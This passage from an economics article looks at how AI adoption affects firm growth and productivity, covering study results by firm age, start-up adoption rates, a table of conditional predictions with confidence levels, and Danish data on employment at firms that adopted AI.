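| 8 years or more | No statistically significant gain |

Chi Mac, one of the study's researchers, suggests that old procedures may make it harder for older firms to integrate AI, but says this can't be tested with the study's data. A growing business is also more likely to keep paying for software, so some of the difference may predate the use of AI. Costs rose nearly in step with revenue and profit margins hardly changed, so these businesses became larger without clearly becoming more efficient.

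New businesses are also adopting sooner. Of those founded in 2025, 6.5 per cent were paying for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2 per cent of those founded in 2019. Part of that increase was inevitable, because there was much less AI to buy in 2019.

Agents cost $14 a month, so they may suit small new firms from the start, like the technology with low fixed costs that Hornbeck and colleagues simulated. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms and have fewer layers of management and more engineers. If these start-ups succeed, they could overtake incumbents that adopted agents early but kept their old structure.

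### Conditional predictions

Each confidence level below is a judgement of how likely the prediction is to come true if its condition holds. It does not account for how likely the condition is.

| If | Then | Confidence | Result that would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers rent out agents of similar quality, and a late firm reaches the same depth of use as an early one | At least half of the productivity gap that opened after the early firm adopted closes within five years of the late firm's start | 70 per cent | More than half of that gap remains between surviving firms that were equally productive before either adopted |
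| Access is equal, but firms differ in how far they reorganise | Depth of use and management practices predict productivity better than the date of adoption | 85 per cent | Adoption date is the better predictor after allowing for earlier productivity |
| Customers in an industry rarely change supplier | Early adopters keep extra market share or profit after their productivity lead has mostly gone | 65 per cent | Their extra share or profit fades as fast as in industries where customers move freely |
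| Agents stay cheap for small firms, and older firms keep their old procedures | Replacement narrows or reverses early incumbents' lead more than catch-up does | 60 per cent | Records of all firms, including closures, trace most of the change to surviving late adopters |
| Agents reliably improve a firm's own methods, and rivals cannot copy the results | The gap widens even between firms with equal depth of use | 75 per cent | The gap between such firms is stable or shrinking three years after the late firm starts |
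| Laboratories give a few firms their best models at least a year before others | Most of the favoured firms' extra lead disappears within three years of general release | 55 per cent | Most of the extra lead remains after three years |

Testing these predictions requires productivity figures from before adoption, the date each firm adopted, regular measures of how deeply it uses the technology, and records of firms that closed. Denmark already has some of this data. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed their wage payments month by month. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further below its earlier trend than at non-adopters. The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, and was mostly due to reduced hiring.

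An 11 per cent drop in employment would mean about 12 per cent more output per worker if the adopters' output had stayed on trend, but it could mean no gain if they had lost business. Researchers could tell which happened by linking the wage records to data on sales and value added. They could then compare the 2023 adopters with similar firms that adopted in 2025, and by 2030 they would have five years of data on the later group.
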